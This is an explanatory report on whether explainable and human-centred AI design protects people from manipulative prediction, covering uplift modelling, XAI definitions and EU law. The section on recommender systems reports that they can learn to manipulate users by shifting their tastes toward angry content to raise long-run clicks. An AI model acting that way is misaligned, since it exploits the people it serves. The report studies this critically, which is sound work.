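# Explainable and human-centric AI design, and whether it protects people from manipulative prediction

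## Prediction, manipulation and what an explanation could do about them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods and designs meant to let people understand why an AI system produced an output. Human-centred AI is a broader research approach that designs AI around people's needs, understanding and control; European law and policy use "human-centric" for a similar ideal. Researchers disagree about exactly what each term covers, but both are associated with the hope of protecting people from manipulation. Companies already use AI to infer what people are like and what will get them to act, and many researchers and legislators expect that a person who learns how such a system works will be harder to steer with it.

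Testing the intuitive idea that explanations protect people from manipulation requires knowing what AI systems predict, because an explanation can accurately describe one prediction while the system uses a different one to influence people.

### From traces to predictions

People leave records behind when they use websites and apps. They provide some deliberately, such as photographs and orders. The rest accumulate without their noticing, such as how long they stayed on a page, where they were, and which advertisements they clicked. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that these records show what a person finds tempting or off-putting, and that information about people's weaknesses, once hard to uncover, is now easy to get.

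Companies turn traces into predictions in much the same way everywhere. An analyst starts with people for whom the company has both the traces and the answer it wants to predict. The answer might be a trait, such as volunteers' scores on a personality questionnaire, or a behaviour, such as whether a customer ordered again within a month. A learning algorithm searches for combinations of traces that correlate with the answer. The company can then apply the resulting model to everybody else, including people who never filled in the questionnaire and would have refused to. The model produces a probability for each person, and it can be profitable across a million people even though it may be wrong about any one of them.

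Much of the evidence about one person therefore comes from other people. Susser and colleagues point out that patterns across a population can reveal dispositions that individuals cannot see in themselves.

*LCM-Promo* (Midavaine, Fok and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates how lapsed customers of iFood, a Brazilian food-ordering platform, will respond to discounts. One component summarises each customer's behaviour from their raw log. A fine-tuned language model then uses this summary and details such as the day and the delivery shift to estimate the probability that each option, including no discount, is the smallest discount that would get the customer to order. Suppose it gives a customer a 10% chance of ordering with no discount, a 5% chance of needing a small one and a 15% chance of needing a large one. The customer's total chance of ordering is then 10% at full price,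 15% with the small discount and 30% with the large one.

In a one-month randomised test against iFood's earlier system, the model raised conversion by 1% and cut spending on promotions by 6%. These gains are modest, and iFood averages the curves over more than a thousand clusters of customers instead of acting on each person's own curve, but the company still rolled the system out to all its lapsed customers. The final calculation represents a customer's susceptibility as a curve, without needing a label like "impulsive" or "hard up", and this will matter when somebody tries to explain it.

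### Predicting what will move someone

A forecast of whether someone will buy is different from an estimate of how much a message would change their chance of buying. Marketers call the change "uplift", and *Learning to rank for uplift modeling* (2020) defines it as a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(act | person, message) − P(act | person, no message)

The first term is the probability that a person with given characteristics acts after getting the message, and the second is the probability that the same person acts without it.

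An online shop might use a model to decide which customers see a banner reading "only 2 left". The model estimates that the banner would raise customer A's chance of buying from 10% to 12%, and customer B's from 10% to 30%. An ordinary sales forecast would rate both customers at 10%, but the banner's uplift, the increase it causes in the chance of buying, is 2 percentage points for A and 20 for B. The shop shows the banner to B because a hundred customers like B would yield twenty extra sales, compared with two from a hundred like A.

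Suppose B asks why the banner appeared, and the shop answers, "Because you viewed shoes." This is true, but A may have viewed the same shoes and seen no banner. The answer omits the shop's estimate that B gives in to scarcity and its aim of profiting from that, which together set B apart from A.

*Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) sorts people into four types by how they respond to a campaign. "Sure things" buy regardless, "lost causes" never buy, and "do-not-disturbs" buy only if the company leaves them alone. The ones worth paying to reach are the "persuadables", who buy only if they see the message. Nobody can observe a customer's type directly, because the same person cannot both see and not see a message at the same moment. Companies therefore usually show the message to a random half of customers, withhold it from the rest, and compare people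 with similar data across the two halves.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses a field experiment that shows how far the two kinds of prediction can diverge. The experiment covered more than 53,000 students at the City University of New York, some of whom got extra texts and emails urging them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who filed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%, and in 2018 from 38% to 50%. The researchers then asked whom the university should remind if it could remind only some students. Choosing those least likely to file, though intuitive, did very poorly. The best policy put students with middling chances of filing first and those with the lowest chances last. By the researchers' estimate, reminding the best-chosen half would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding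 everyone in 2017.

The students presumably wanted the money, and hardly anyone would call the reminders sinister. But a shop can use uplift as well as a university, and in either case the people targeted would struggle to guess how their behaviour affects what they are sent. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025) reports a test on more than 20 million customers in which an algorithm for personal discounts, though not strictly an uplift model, raised average revenue per user by 4.5%. Its best discounts tended to go to customers who opened the most emails, on the theory that they were looking for bargains.

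### When a recommender changes its users

The shop looks for customers who are already likely to respond. A recommender system, the software that chooses what appears next in a feed, deals with the same people day after day, so it can also score well by changing how they respond.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal diagram to show how a system can be rewarded for changing its users. At each step, the system picks posts to suit the user's current state, such as their interests and mood. The user's reaction determines the system's reward, and the posts also change the user's state at the next step. If the designers train the system to maximise the sum of rewards over time, it can increase later rewards by making the user easier to please or predict.

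Suppose a hypothetical user clicks on 30% of the documentaries in their feed and 20% of the angry political clips, but after seeing ten such clips develops a taste for them and clicks on 50%. A system that maximises only the next click shows documentaries and gets about 30 clicks per hundred posts. A system that maximises clicks over the whole hundred shows angry clips from the start and gets 47, with 2 from the first ten posts and 45 from the other ninety. The second system does much better by the platform's own measure, but it does so by changing the user's taste, without learning any more about what they came for.

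A recommender can also exploit a user without changing their tastes. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a long video series that viewers keep watching because of the time they have already put in. Optimising only for the next click does not fully solve the problem. Engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust such systems, and if they keep whichever version earns more over the long run, their choices can favour the same strategies.

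It is harder to say how much of this happens in practice. *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024) benchmarked several recommendation algorithms on synthetic and real-world datasets, scoring each for manipulation and preference shifts. A high click-through rate did not necessarily mean that an algorithm had captured users' initial preferences better; it could come from prompting users to choose items they had not initially favoured. These results come from a benchmark, and the evidence from live platforms is circumstantial. Carroll and colleagues note that companies have had to deliberately push angry and clickbait content down their rankings, which is what one would expect if their systems had learned to push it up. Network effects and demand for such content could also explain some of its prominence, and outside researchers seldom get the access they would need to find out.

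### What counts as manipulation

Not all influence is wrong, and philosophers have tried to say which kinds are. Writers on digital ethics most often cite the account by Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's power to decide by offering arguments or incentives. Coercion removes every acceptable option except one, and the victim knows it. Manipulation interferes with a person's decision-making without their awareness, usually by exploiting some weakness in how they think or feel.

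In their example, you love martinis but should not drink. If your friends parade martinis in front of you and you give in, they have tempted you, but you knew what they were doing and the choice was yours. Suppose other friends, who know you worry about your weight, quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are bound to see them, and you stay sober. Those friends have manipulated you, even though you approve of the result. So on this account manipulation need not harm anyone's interests, though it must be intentional. Targeting makes it worse, because an influence fitted to one person's weakness is harder to resist.

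Manipulation damages autonomy, which is a person's ability to form and act on judgements they would endorse on reflection. For Susser and colleagues, autonomous people take their own reasons for acting as the ones that count. They need not be perfectly rational, and they can be influenced by emotions, habits and friends and be only part-authors of their own lives.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is careless influence and need not be hidden. On his account, a manipulator tries to get someone to do something by a certain method, without caring whether the method reveals to that person any reasons for doing it. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online advertising who is about to turn thirty. She knows exactly why baby products are filling her screen, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Whether an influence can remain manipulative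 after it has been disclosed is still disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) counts nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as hard cases for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Both camps could accept a loose definition on which manipulation works by bypassing a person's judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it, though many accounts add that it must also be hidden.

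Both philosophical accounts were written with a human manipulator in mind. Carroll and colleagues propose four criteria for manipulation, meant to cover systems that come to manipulate people without any designer wanting them to.

- Incentive: influencing the person raises the reward that the system gets in training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, as opposed to stumbling into it. This is a claim about patterns of behaviour and does not credit the system with a mind.
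- Covertness: the person is unaware, to some degree, of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or want.
- Harm: on one proposal they discuss, the person would have been better off without the system's action.

Carroll and colleagues treat incentive, intent, covertness and harm as axes along which definitions vary, and find difficulties with each, which the shop's banner illustrates. The incentive is obvious if the shop tunes its model to increase sales. The intent belongs to the shop's managers, since the model only subtracts one probability from another. The banner is only partly covert, because B sees it but not the reason for it. It helped B if B had been after those shoes for weeks and the stock really was low, but not if they were a third pair that B could not afford. It makes little difference whether "only 2 left" is true, because people can manipulate each other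 with facts. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and brings up recent, real crashes.

In this report, "manipulative prediction" means using an inference about a person, such as a trait, a mood or a susceptibility, to manipulate that person. It is not an established term. The clearest case in Susser and colleagues concerns a leaked Facebook document that an Australian newspaper reported on in 2017. According to the newspaper, the document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as fourteen at moments when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook called the newspaper's report misleading and denied offering such targeting. If a company did do this, predicting the mood and exploiting it would be parts of a single act.

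### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is an answer to a why-question about a system's output, given to a particular person. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) stresses that whether an explanation works depends on who receives it, what they already know and what they want it for.

Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. One well-known method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model, fits a linear formula to the results, and uses the formula's weights as the scores. Another, SHAP, divides the credit among the inputs using a rule from cooperative game theory. B might see a bar chart in which "viewed shoes" has the longest bar.

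A counterfactual explanation describes a change, usually the smallest available, that would have produced a different output. For B, it might be "if you had not bought within minutes of a low-stock notice last spring, this banner would not have appeared".

An explanation by example points to similar cases, such as earlier customers whom the model treated in the same way.

A natural-language reason is a sentence or two of ordinary prose. A programmer may write it in advance, or a language model may compose it on the spot. Some researchers train systems on explanations people have written, so that the output resembles what a person would say.

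A neural network's internal activations are the intermediate numbers it computes. Researchers can train a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to recover some property from them. Carroll and colleagues cite work on agents trained to play capture-the-flag, in which certain activation patterns corresponded to the status of the flag. In principle, the same approach could expose a chatbot's user model, which is what it has inferred about the person using it, even if the chatbot never states it.

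The same method can produce different explanations depending on which estimate the shop applies it to. Feature attribution ranks "viewed shoes" highest for the sales forecast, but for the uplift estimate it may well rank B's record of buying under time pressure highest.

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it sounds right to the person who gets it, without being faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output. LIME's formula approximates the model in the neighbourhood of one case and can misrepresent it. Explanations modelled on human ones are even further from the model's actual workings. Liao and Varshney call them "a complete approximation", useful to laypeople who want a sense of whether a prediction makes sense. They mention a metric for catching unfaithful explanations, but add that the field lacks principled ways to find the limits of such methods and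 communicate them. Recipients will struggle to notice an unfaithful explanation because they can judge it only by how it sounds. "Because you viewed shoes" raises a different problem, since it can be faithful to one part of the process and still leave out the part that mattered.

### Why an explanation might protect someone

The case for explanation as a defence follows almost directly from the hidden-influence account. On this account, an influence manipulates someone only while they are unaware of it, and an explanation makes them aware. Susser and colleagues argue that people treat an influence they know about as one more consideration, which they can weigh, discount or guard against. Whatever they then decide is their own decision. Carroll and colleagues make a similar but more guarded argument that covert action seems less possible if a person understands how the system operates.

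Any step in that chain can fail, so an explanation has to meet five conditions. If it does not meet all of them, the person is little better off than before.

1. It must disclose the inference and the aim that do the steering. Awareness of something or other is not enough. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has asked what exactly an influencer must reveal for an influence to stop being hidden, and whether a graphic warning on a cigarette packet has to come with an account of the psychology that makes it effective. Susser and colleagues answer that it does not, because people can already guess roughly why the warning is there and how it works. What would make it manipulative is a concealed purpose that upset those assumptions, for instance if the alcohol lobby had paid for the warnings to move smokers on to drink. B, likewise, has no need of the shop's code. B needs to know that the shop expects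 a scarcity message to work on B and is using it for that reason.

2. It must be accurate. Someone who gets a plausible but unfaithful explanation will guard against the wrong thing, and may relax about the right one.

3. The person must notice it and understand it. People look through their screens much as they look through glasses, Susser and colleagues observe, and rarely think about the device itself. Carroll and colleagues add that even where experts do understand a recommender, getting that understanding across to the public is a separate obstacle.

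4. It must change the person's judgement or conduct. This is the link that Zaire puts in doubt, since she knows everything an explanation could tell her about the advertisements and they affect her all the same. A defender of the hidden-influence view can reply that she is at least wavering with her eyes open. Even so, if people who have read an explanation behave exactly like people who have not, it is hard to credit the explanation with protecting them.

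5. It must leave the person something to do. Some pressure is entirely visible. Uber's app lines up a driver's next ride before the current one has ended, and Susser and colleagues decline to call this clearly manipulative because drivers can see perfectly well what is going on. For the same reason an explanation would add little. A driver who wants to stop and think needs a way to pause the queue, and B, having learned what the banner is for, needs at least a way to turn such banners off or to shop somewhere else.

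## How researchers define explainable and human-centred AI

The researchers who developed the field of explainable AI mostly had someone other than B in mind. They generally credit the abbreviation XAI to a programme that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, launched in May 2017. The programme was intended for military analysts and operators, who were not being sold anything.

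### What DARPA counted as success

Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, give the example of an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a data-mining system. Many of these are false alarms, and the analyst must decide which to pursue. DARPA defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their outputs to such a user, show their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. The most accurate methods of the time, such as deep neural networks, tended to be the hardest to understand. Eleven teams therefore worked on making accurate models explainable, while a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

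DARPA also set out how to tell whether an explanation had worked. Its framework had four main measures and a fifth for extra credit.

- Satisfaction: users rate the explanation as clear and useful.
- Mental model: users understand single decisions and the system as a whole, and can predict what it will do.
- Task performance: users make better decisions with the explanation.
- Trust: users rely on the system to an appropriate degree.
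- Correctability (the extra credit): users can identify and correct the system's errors.

The teams compared people who got full explanations with people who got partial ones or none, and with people using a conventional system that could not give explanations. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 slide presentation, Turek reported that about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's studies. Participants preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong. In one study, radiologists saw example images chosen to show how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs, and they could then predict the algorithm's output better than they could predict the condition itself.

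All of these measures suit a user who wants the same thing as the organisation that runs the system. The Department of Defense wants its analyst to catch the false alarms, but the shop has no such wish for B. It doesn't consider the banner an error, because the model correctly predicts that scarcity works on B. "Appropriate trust" helps little here, because B could trust the model exactly as much as its accuracy deserves and the shop could still use it to manipulate B.

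### Explainable to whom?

The first critics of the field said it neglected users in general. Miller (2017) observed in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, although philosophers and psychologists had spent decades studying how people explain things to each other.

Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, turned this complaint into a research programme called human-centred explainable AI. It grew out of a more conventional project, in which they trained a neural network on explanations written by people so that an AI agent could justify its moves in plain English as though a person had made them. They then tested whether people found the results plausible. In *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, published in The Gradient, Ehsan looks back on that work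 and rejects what he calls a myth, that everything will be fine if researchers can open the black box. An explanation is always for a particular audience, and the engineer who builds a self-driving car needs a different one from the passenger.

Ehsan's main example is a technology company that had built an AI system to help cybersecurity analysts find firewall ports that people had forgotten to close. The system was accurate and explained its recommendations, but the analysts hardly used it. The company assumed that it needed better explanations and hired Ehsan to produce them. He interviewed and observed the people involved and found that the analysts ignored the system because they would take the blame if they followed a bad recommendation, and they had no legitimate way to contest what it recommended. They wanted to see how colleagues, who also had jobs to lose, had handled similar recommendations.

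Ehsan says that engagement "shot through the roof" once the company added this, but gives no figures. Engagement is also weak evidence of success, since the feed full of angry clips had plenty of it too. The analysts' only way to refuse the tool had been to ignore it. They may have returned because they could now dispute its output, or merely because they had stopped resisting.

### Who did what, when and why

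In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) developed this idea in detail as "social transparency". They define an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argue that the answer often lies outside the model. For example, a salesperson may fully understand how a pricing tool reached its figure and still lose the contract because the client has a budget problem that isn't in the tool's data.

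The researchers held four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies and asked what they would want to know about other users of an AI system. The participants settled on four things: who did what with the system's earlier recommendations, when, and why. The researchers drew a mock-up of a sales tool and used it to interview 29 people at six companies, most of whom worked in sales, cybersecurity or healthcare.

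Each participant played a salesperson pricing a piece of software for a client. The screen first showed the AI's recommended price of $100 and the factors behind it, such as the product's cost and the seller's quota. The participant named a price and rated their confidence in it out of ten. The interviewer then revealed how many colleagues had received the recommendation before and how many had sold at that price, and next showed the records of three of them. Each record gave the colleague's name, photograph and job title, whether they had accepted the AI's price, whether the sale had gone through, the date, and a comment with their reasons. One colleague, a director, had offered a discount below cost to keep a customer. The participant then set a final price.

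Twenty-six of the 29 participants lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Twenty-four became more confident, and average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3. Participants cared most about what colleagues had done and why, and less about who they were and when they did it. A security analyst pointed out that "people are black boxes too". One salesperson complained that the pricing tool at work gave only a confidence level and "gibberish that the engineers will understand", and was usable only because other sellers filled in the background.

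Of the participants' comments, those about overruling AI systems matter most for autonomy. Most participants had to use these systems because their employers required it, and several found it risky to overrule one. One participant said that knowing even one colleague had done so would spread the risk. A chart of the model's inputs can show people that a recommendation is doubtful, but it does not make it any safer for them to reject it.

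The prices may also show how easily people can be swayed. The researchers wrote all three comments, which moved nearly everyone in the same direction and left most of them more confident. The exercise had no comparison group and did not establish that $73.80 was a better price than $110.70. Ehsan and colleagues say they did not design the study to measure effects. Their participants also warned of groupthink and of deferring to senior people, and one said that an employer that favours surveillance could use the records to monitor its staff.

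These dangers would be worse in a shop. Suppose the shop offered B social transparency by saying, "Forty customers saw this banner last week and 30 bought. Maria bought because she didn't want to miss out." This could all be true and still be a sales pitch. The design as tested makes a system's users visible to one another, but a person facing manipulation needs to see the people who run the system. B would learn far more if the shop answered the same four questions about itself: who at the company decided to use the banner, what they hoped to gain, when they began, and why they picked B.

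Such an account would at least be technically easy. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), which restates the idea for the era of large language models, points out that designers can add this sort of context without changing the model, whether or not anyone can see inside it. The shop's managers could supply the context for the banner because they already know what they want it to do.

### The definitions, applied to the banner

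Some researchers define an explanation as an answer to a why-question, while others emphasize its audience. A much-cited 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues defines explainable AI as AI that gives reasons or details to make its functioning clear or easy to understand for a particular audience. Liao and Varshney, as the previous section mentioned, say an explanation's success depends on what the recipient knows and wants.

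"Human-centred" is a broader term still, even without the meaning European lawmakers give to "human-centric". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave one of the best-known accounts, also in 2020. He treated automation and human control as separate dimensions and urged designers to aim for high levels of both, whereas engineers had often assumed that more of one meant less of the other. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the picture and can override the settings.

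Ehsan and Riedl instead call for a habit of questioning the field's assumptions and designing around the values of the people affected. Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, reviewed the field and found its boundaries so blurred that they proposed a new definition. Under this definition, human-centred explainable AI is a design process that supports users' understanding through meaningful interactions suited to the context. The resulting explanations should have at least one of ten characteristics, such as being simple, accurate, interactive or controllable.

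The shop's answer to B, "Because you viewed shoes", fares very differently under these definitions.

| Whose definition | What it requires | Does "Because you viewed shoes" meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, as described by Gunning and Aha | Reasons, strengths and weaknesses, future behaviour | No. B still cannot predict when the next banner will appear. |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Reasons or details that are clear to a given audience | Probably. Any shopper can follow it. |
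| Ehsan and colleagues | An answer to a why-question | Yes, for one of the questions B might be asking. |
| Liao and Varshney | Usefulness for the recipient's own purpose | Yes if B is idly curious, no if B wants to resist pressure. |
| Shneiderman | High automation with high human control | No. B has no way to turn the banners off. |
| Ehsan and Riedl, in The Gradient | Attention to the values of those affected | Not unless the shop found out what customers like B object to. |
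| Hughes and colleagues | A design process, and at least one of ten characteristics | Possibly. It is certainly simple. |

The shop can choose which why-question to answer. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) discusses people's preference for contrastive explanations, which give the reason one thing happened rather than another. For B, the natural contrast is with customer A, who viewed the same shoes and saw no banner, so a definition that required a contrastive answer would prevent the shop's easiest evasion.

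Accounts of "human-centred" AI differ on whether the user's understanding is the main goal. A switch that turned off scarcity banners would go a long way towards satisfying Shneiderman, even if B never learned why the banners had appeared. Hughes and colleagues put understanding at the centre and treat control as one of ten desirable characteristics. Depending on the account, a banner could therefore count as human-centred if it were fully explained but inescapable, or if B could dismiss it for good but never got an explanation, even though B needs both the explanation and the switch.

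### What the design principles cover

Hughes and colleagues derived their definition from the field's advice to designers. They searched two databases for papers from before November 2023, screened 414, and kept 35 that offered principles specifically for human-centred explainable AI. They broke the advice in these papers into 330 principles, which they sorted into 43 categories.

They did not count how many principles concern autonomy or manipulation, and no category is named after either. The nearest is "controllable", which holds 7 principles, about 2% of the total, on keeping users in charge and not undermining their agency. A generous reader could add 8 that invite users to question an explanation, 6 on engaging users, partly to give them more say in decisions, and 11 on telling users why the system exists. That makes 32, or just under a tenth of the total. The last group sounds like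 what B needs, which is to know the shop's aim, but one of its principles is to "explain why the platform is useful to your end users", and a shop could do that with marketing copy that doesn't disclose its aim.

Trust, usability and performance have no categories named after them either, so the missing names are weaker evidence than the contents of the categories. Thirteen principles are about keeping explanations suitably simple, 8 about presenting them, 5 about making them understandable to non-specialists and 4 about not overloading people. These 30 principles on ease of use outnumber the 7 on control. Trust mostly appears as a benefit of following other advice, such as helping people learn how the system works. The counts depend on how one sorts the principles, and Hughes and colleagues expect that other researchers would sort them differently.

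The settings studied explain some of the imbalance. Fifteen of the 35 papers are about healthcare, one is about recommender systems, and none is about advertising. A doctor using a diagnostic tool has good reason to worry about errors but much less reason to worry that the tool is manipulating them.

### What the evaluations measure

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, surveyed 100 articles containing 121 user studies of search engines, recommenders and similar systems. In the articles' definitions of explainable AI (XAI), the most common words for its purpose were "understand" (15 times) and "transparency" (8 times). "Trust" occurred 4 times.

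Researchers most often measured people's experience of an explanation, chiefly whether they found it satisfying or useful. Measures of ethics were sparse and inconsistent. Those that Zhang and colleagues found covered transparency, trust in the explanation, and "scrutability", which means that users can correct a system's reasoning or change the preferences it has recorded for them. Scrutability is the measure closest to B's problem, because a scrutable shop would let B find and delete the entry for buying under pressure.

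A company that chose explanations by customer satisfaction might well pick ones that protect B less. B may be content with "Because you viewed shoes", which is short and makes the shop seem attentive. "We show you this because you tend to give in when you think stock is low" is more accurate but much less pleasant to read.

Zhang and colleagues catalogued measures of explanations rather than of their effects on people's decisions, so their survey does not show that nobody studies those effects. It does show that the typical study is short and small. They classify 46 studies as purely quantitative experiments and identify one of these as a field experiment, in which people used a system for four days. Two-thirds of all the studies surveyed had fewer than 100 participants. Research of this kind would reveal little about a feed that changes somebody's tastes over several months.

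### Whether a system can fail

Critics can fairly object that these definitions are so broad that almost any system could meet them. Under the definition from Hughes and colleagues, for example, explanations need only one of the ten characteristics, and the process is hard for an outsider to inspect. A shop that held a couple of workshops with customers before choosing the explanation "Because you viewed shoes" could plausibly claim to meet it.

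In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a "good" explanation is ill-defined and that current explanations may create an illusion of accountability. Of the five purposes they list for explaining AI, the first is to get people to accept and adopt it. By that standard, the shop's explanation succeeds if B stops minding the banner. They also note that a single output can have several satisfactory explanations, so whoever writes the explanation can choose among them. In their example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan request. It withholds another explanation, that she would have got the loan if she had been a man. The first explanation can be accurate and still leave her unaware that she has grounds for complaint.

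The best reply to the criticism, found in the same paper, is that explanations have to vary because people need them for different things. A developer looking for a fault wants detail that would overwhelm a customer, and a regulator wants documentation that neither of them would read. Martens and colleagues suggest that a good explanation fits the recipient's mental picture, given their goal and circumstances, so a single standard would suit one group at the expense of the rest. They add that people will demand more of explanations where the stakes are high, as in lending and recruitment, than in "low-risk applications" such as targeted advertising.

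That ranking is reasonable for a single banner advertisement. But it also sets the lowest expectations for advertising, whose whole product is influence, even though a person may see thousands of advertisements for every loan they apply for.

The reply justifies giving different explanations to different people, but designers still have to decide beforehand whom an explanation is for and how it could fail. DARPA's teams had to do this, despite the limits of their measures. For B, it would be enough to start by asking whether B, after reading the explanation, can say why A saw no banner and can stop the next one from appearing. The shop could put both questions to a few hundred customers, and "Because you viewed shoes" would fail.

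## Human-centric AI in European law: the ban on manipulation and the right to an explanation

Shops are unlikely to ask their customers those two questions unless they are required to. The European Union bans some manipulation by AI and requires companies to explain some of what their systems do. In the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, the EU describes the kind of AI it wants as "human-centric".

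### What "human-centric" means in the law

*Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* gives the fullest account of the term "human-centric AI". A group of experts appointed in 2018 by the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the guidelines in April 2019. They describe human-centric AI as an approach that keeps human values central to how people develop, use and monitor AI systems, by ensuring respect for fundamental rights. They set out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability.

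Respect for autonomy meant that AI systems should not unjustifiably "subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans". Explicability meant that companies should be open about what a system can do and what it is for and, as far as possible, explain its decisions to the people affected. The guidelines were voluntary, but a shop that followed these principles would probably never have shown B the banner, or else would have told B what it was for.

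The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is binding. *Article 1*, on the Commission's official AI Act Service Desk website, gives the Act's purpose as improving the internal market and promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Neither Article 1 nor the Act's list of definitions defines "human-centric". The closest thing to a definition is in a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation but creates no duties. It describes human-centric AI as a tool for people, with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being. B therefore cannot bring a case because a banner fails to be human-centric, and has to find a more specific rule that the shop has broken.

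### The ban, applied to the banner

Article 5 of the AI Act lists prohibited practices, starting with manipulation. Point (a) applies only if all of the following are true.

- Technique: the AI system uses subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Distortion: the technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
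- Impaired decision: it appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- Harm: the result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

Point (b) covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired decision. A lender that used AI to find desperate people and push ruinous loans at them could therefore violate point (b) even if every borrower understood the terms.

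*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), concludes that the ban can apply even without any intention to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" in point (a) suggests that intent is required. This matters most for recommender systems, which may learn to exploit people even if no designer wants them to.

The shop's uplift model is probably an AI system in the Act's sense, since it learned from data whom to target. B can see the banner, so the technique is not subliminal, but it is deceptive if there are really fifty pairs in the warehouse. If the stock claim is true, B would have to argue that singling out people who give in to scarcity is purposefully manipulative. The European Commission's February 2025 *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* support that argument. Their examples of manipulative techniques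 include tailoring highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data or weaknesses, where this leads to significant harm.

Distortion is unusually easy to show here, because the shop has already estimated the banner's uplift. Nobody can tell which customers like B bought only because of the banner, but the Act protects groups as well as individuals. It is harder to show that the banner impairs customers' ability to make an informed decision, because a true statement about stock is information, and some customers will be glad to have it.

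The claim would almost certainly fail on harm. Recital 29 describes significant harm as a sufficiently important adverse effect on someone's physical or psychological health or financial interests, and buying one unnecessary pair of shoes falls well short of that. A compulsive shopper whom the shop had steered into debt over many months would have a better case. Point (b) does not help B either, since a weakness for scarcity is unrelated to age, disability or poverty. But if the people the model targeted most turned out to be mostly in financial trouble, the shop might break point (b) without knowing it, because its model, like iFood's, does not label anyone that way.

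Susser and colleagues would call the banner manipulative whether or not it hurt anyone. The AI Act leaves nearly all such everyday manipulation alone.

### Whether transparency makes a practice lawful

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion partly by transparency. Under its guidelines, a persuasive system explains its aims and how it works, gives accurate information and lets people make up their own minds. One example is a system that makes personalised recommendations with transparent algorithms and gives users control over them. A company could take this to mean that it only needs to publish an explanation and add a settings page, without changing anything else.

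Recital 29 counts against that reading because it extends manipulation to techniques that people know about but are "not able to control or resist". The drafters thus sided, at least in part, with Klenk against the hidden-influence account. The Commission also gives the example of a chatbot that might manipulate its users. To ensure that the chatbot causes no significant harm, it expects the provider to take precautions that include transparency, user control, safe design, technical safeguards and restrictions on use. Openness is therefore evidence in a company's favour, but it does not excuse the company if users still come to serious harm. It should count for even less under point (b), because that prohibition does not depend on what the victim understood.

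The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains that the guidelines are non-binding and that authorities must assess each case on its facts. Under Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices, including in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. Much of the ban's reach therefore depends on what other laws require companies to disclose.

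### Who can demand an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask whether an organisation has made such decisions about them and, if so, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

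Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The phrase "to obtain an explanation" appears in a recital but not in Article 22, and in 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that no such right existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

The case began when a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian woman, identified as CK, on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at her score, it told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that heard the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good, although the actual profile had led the operator to turn her down.

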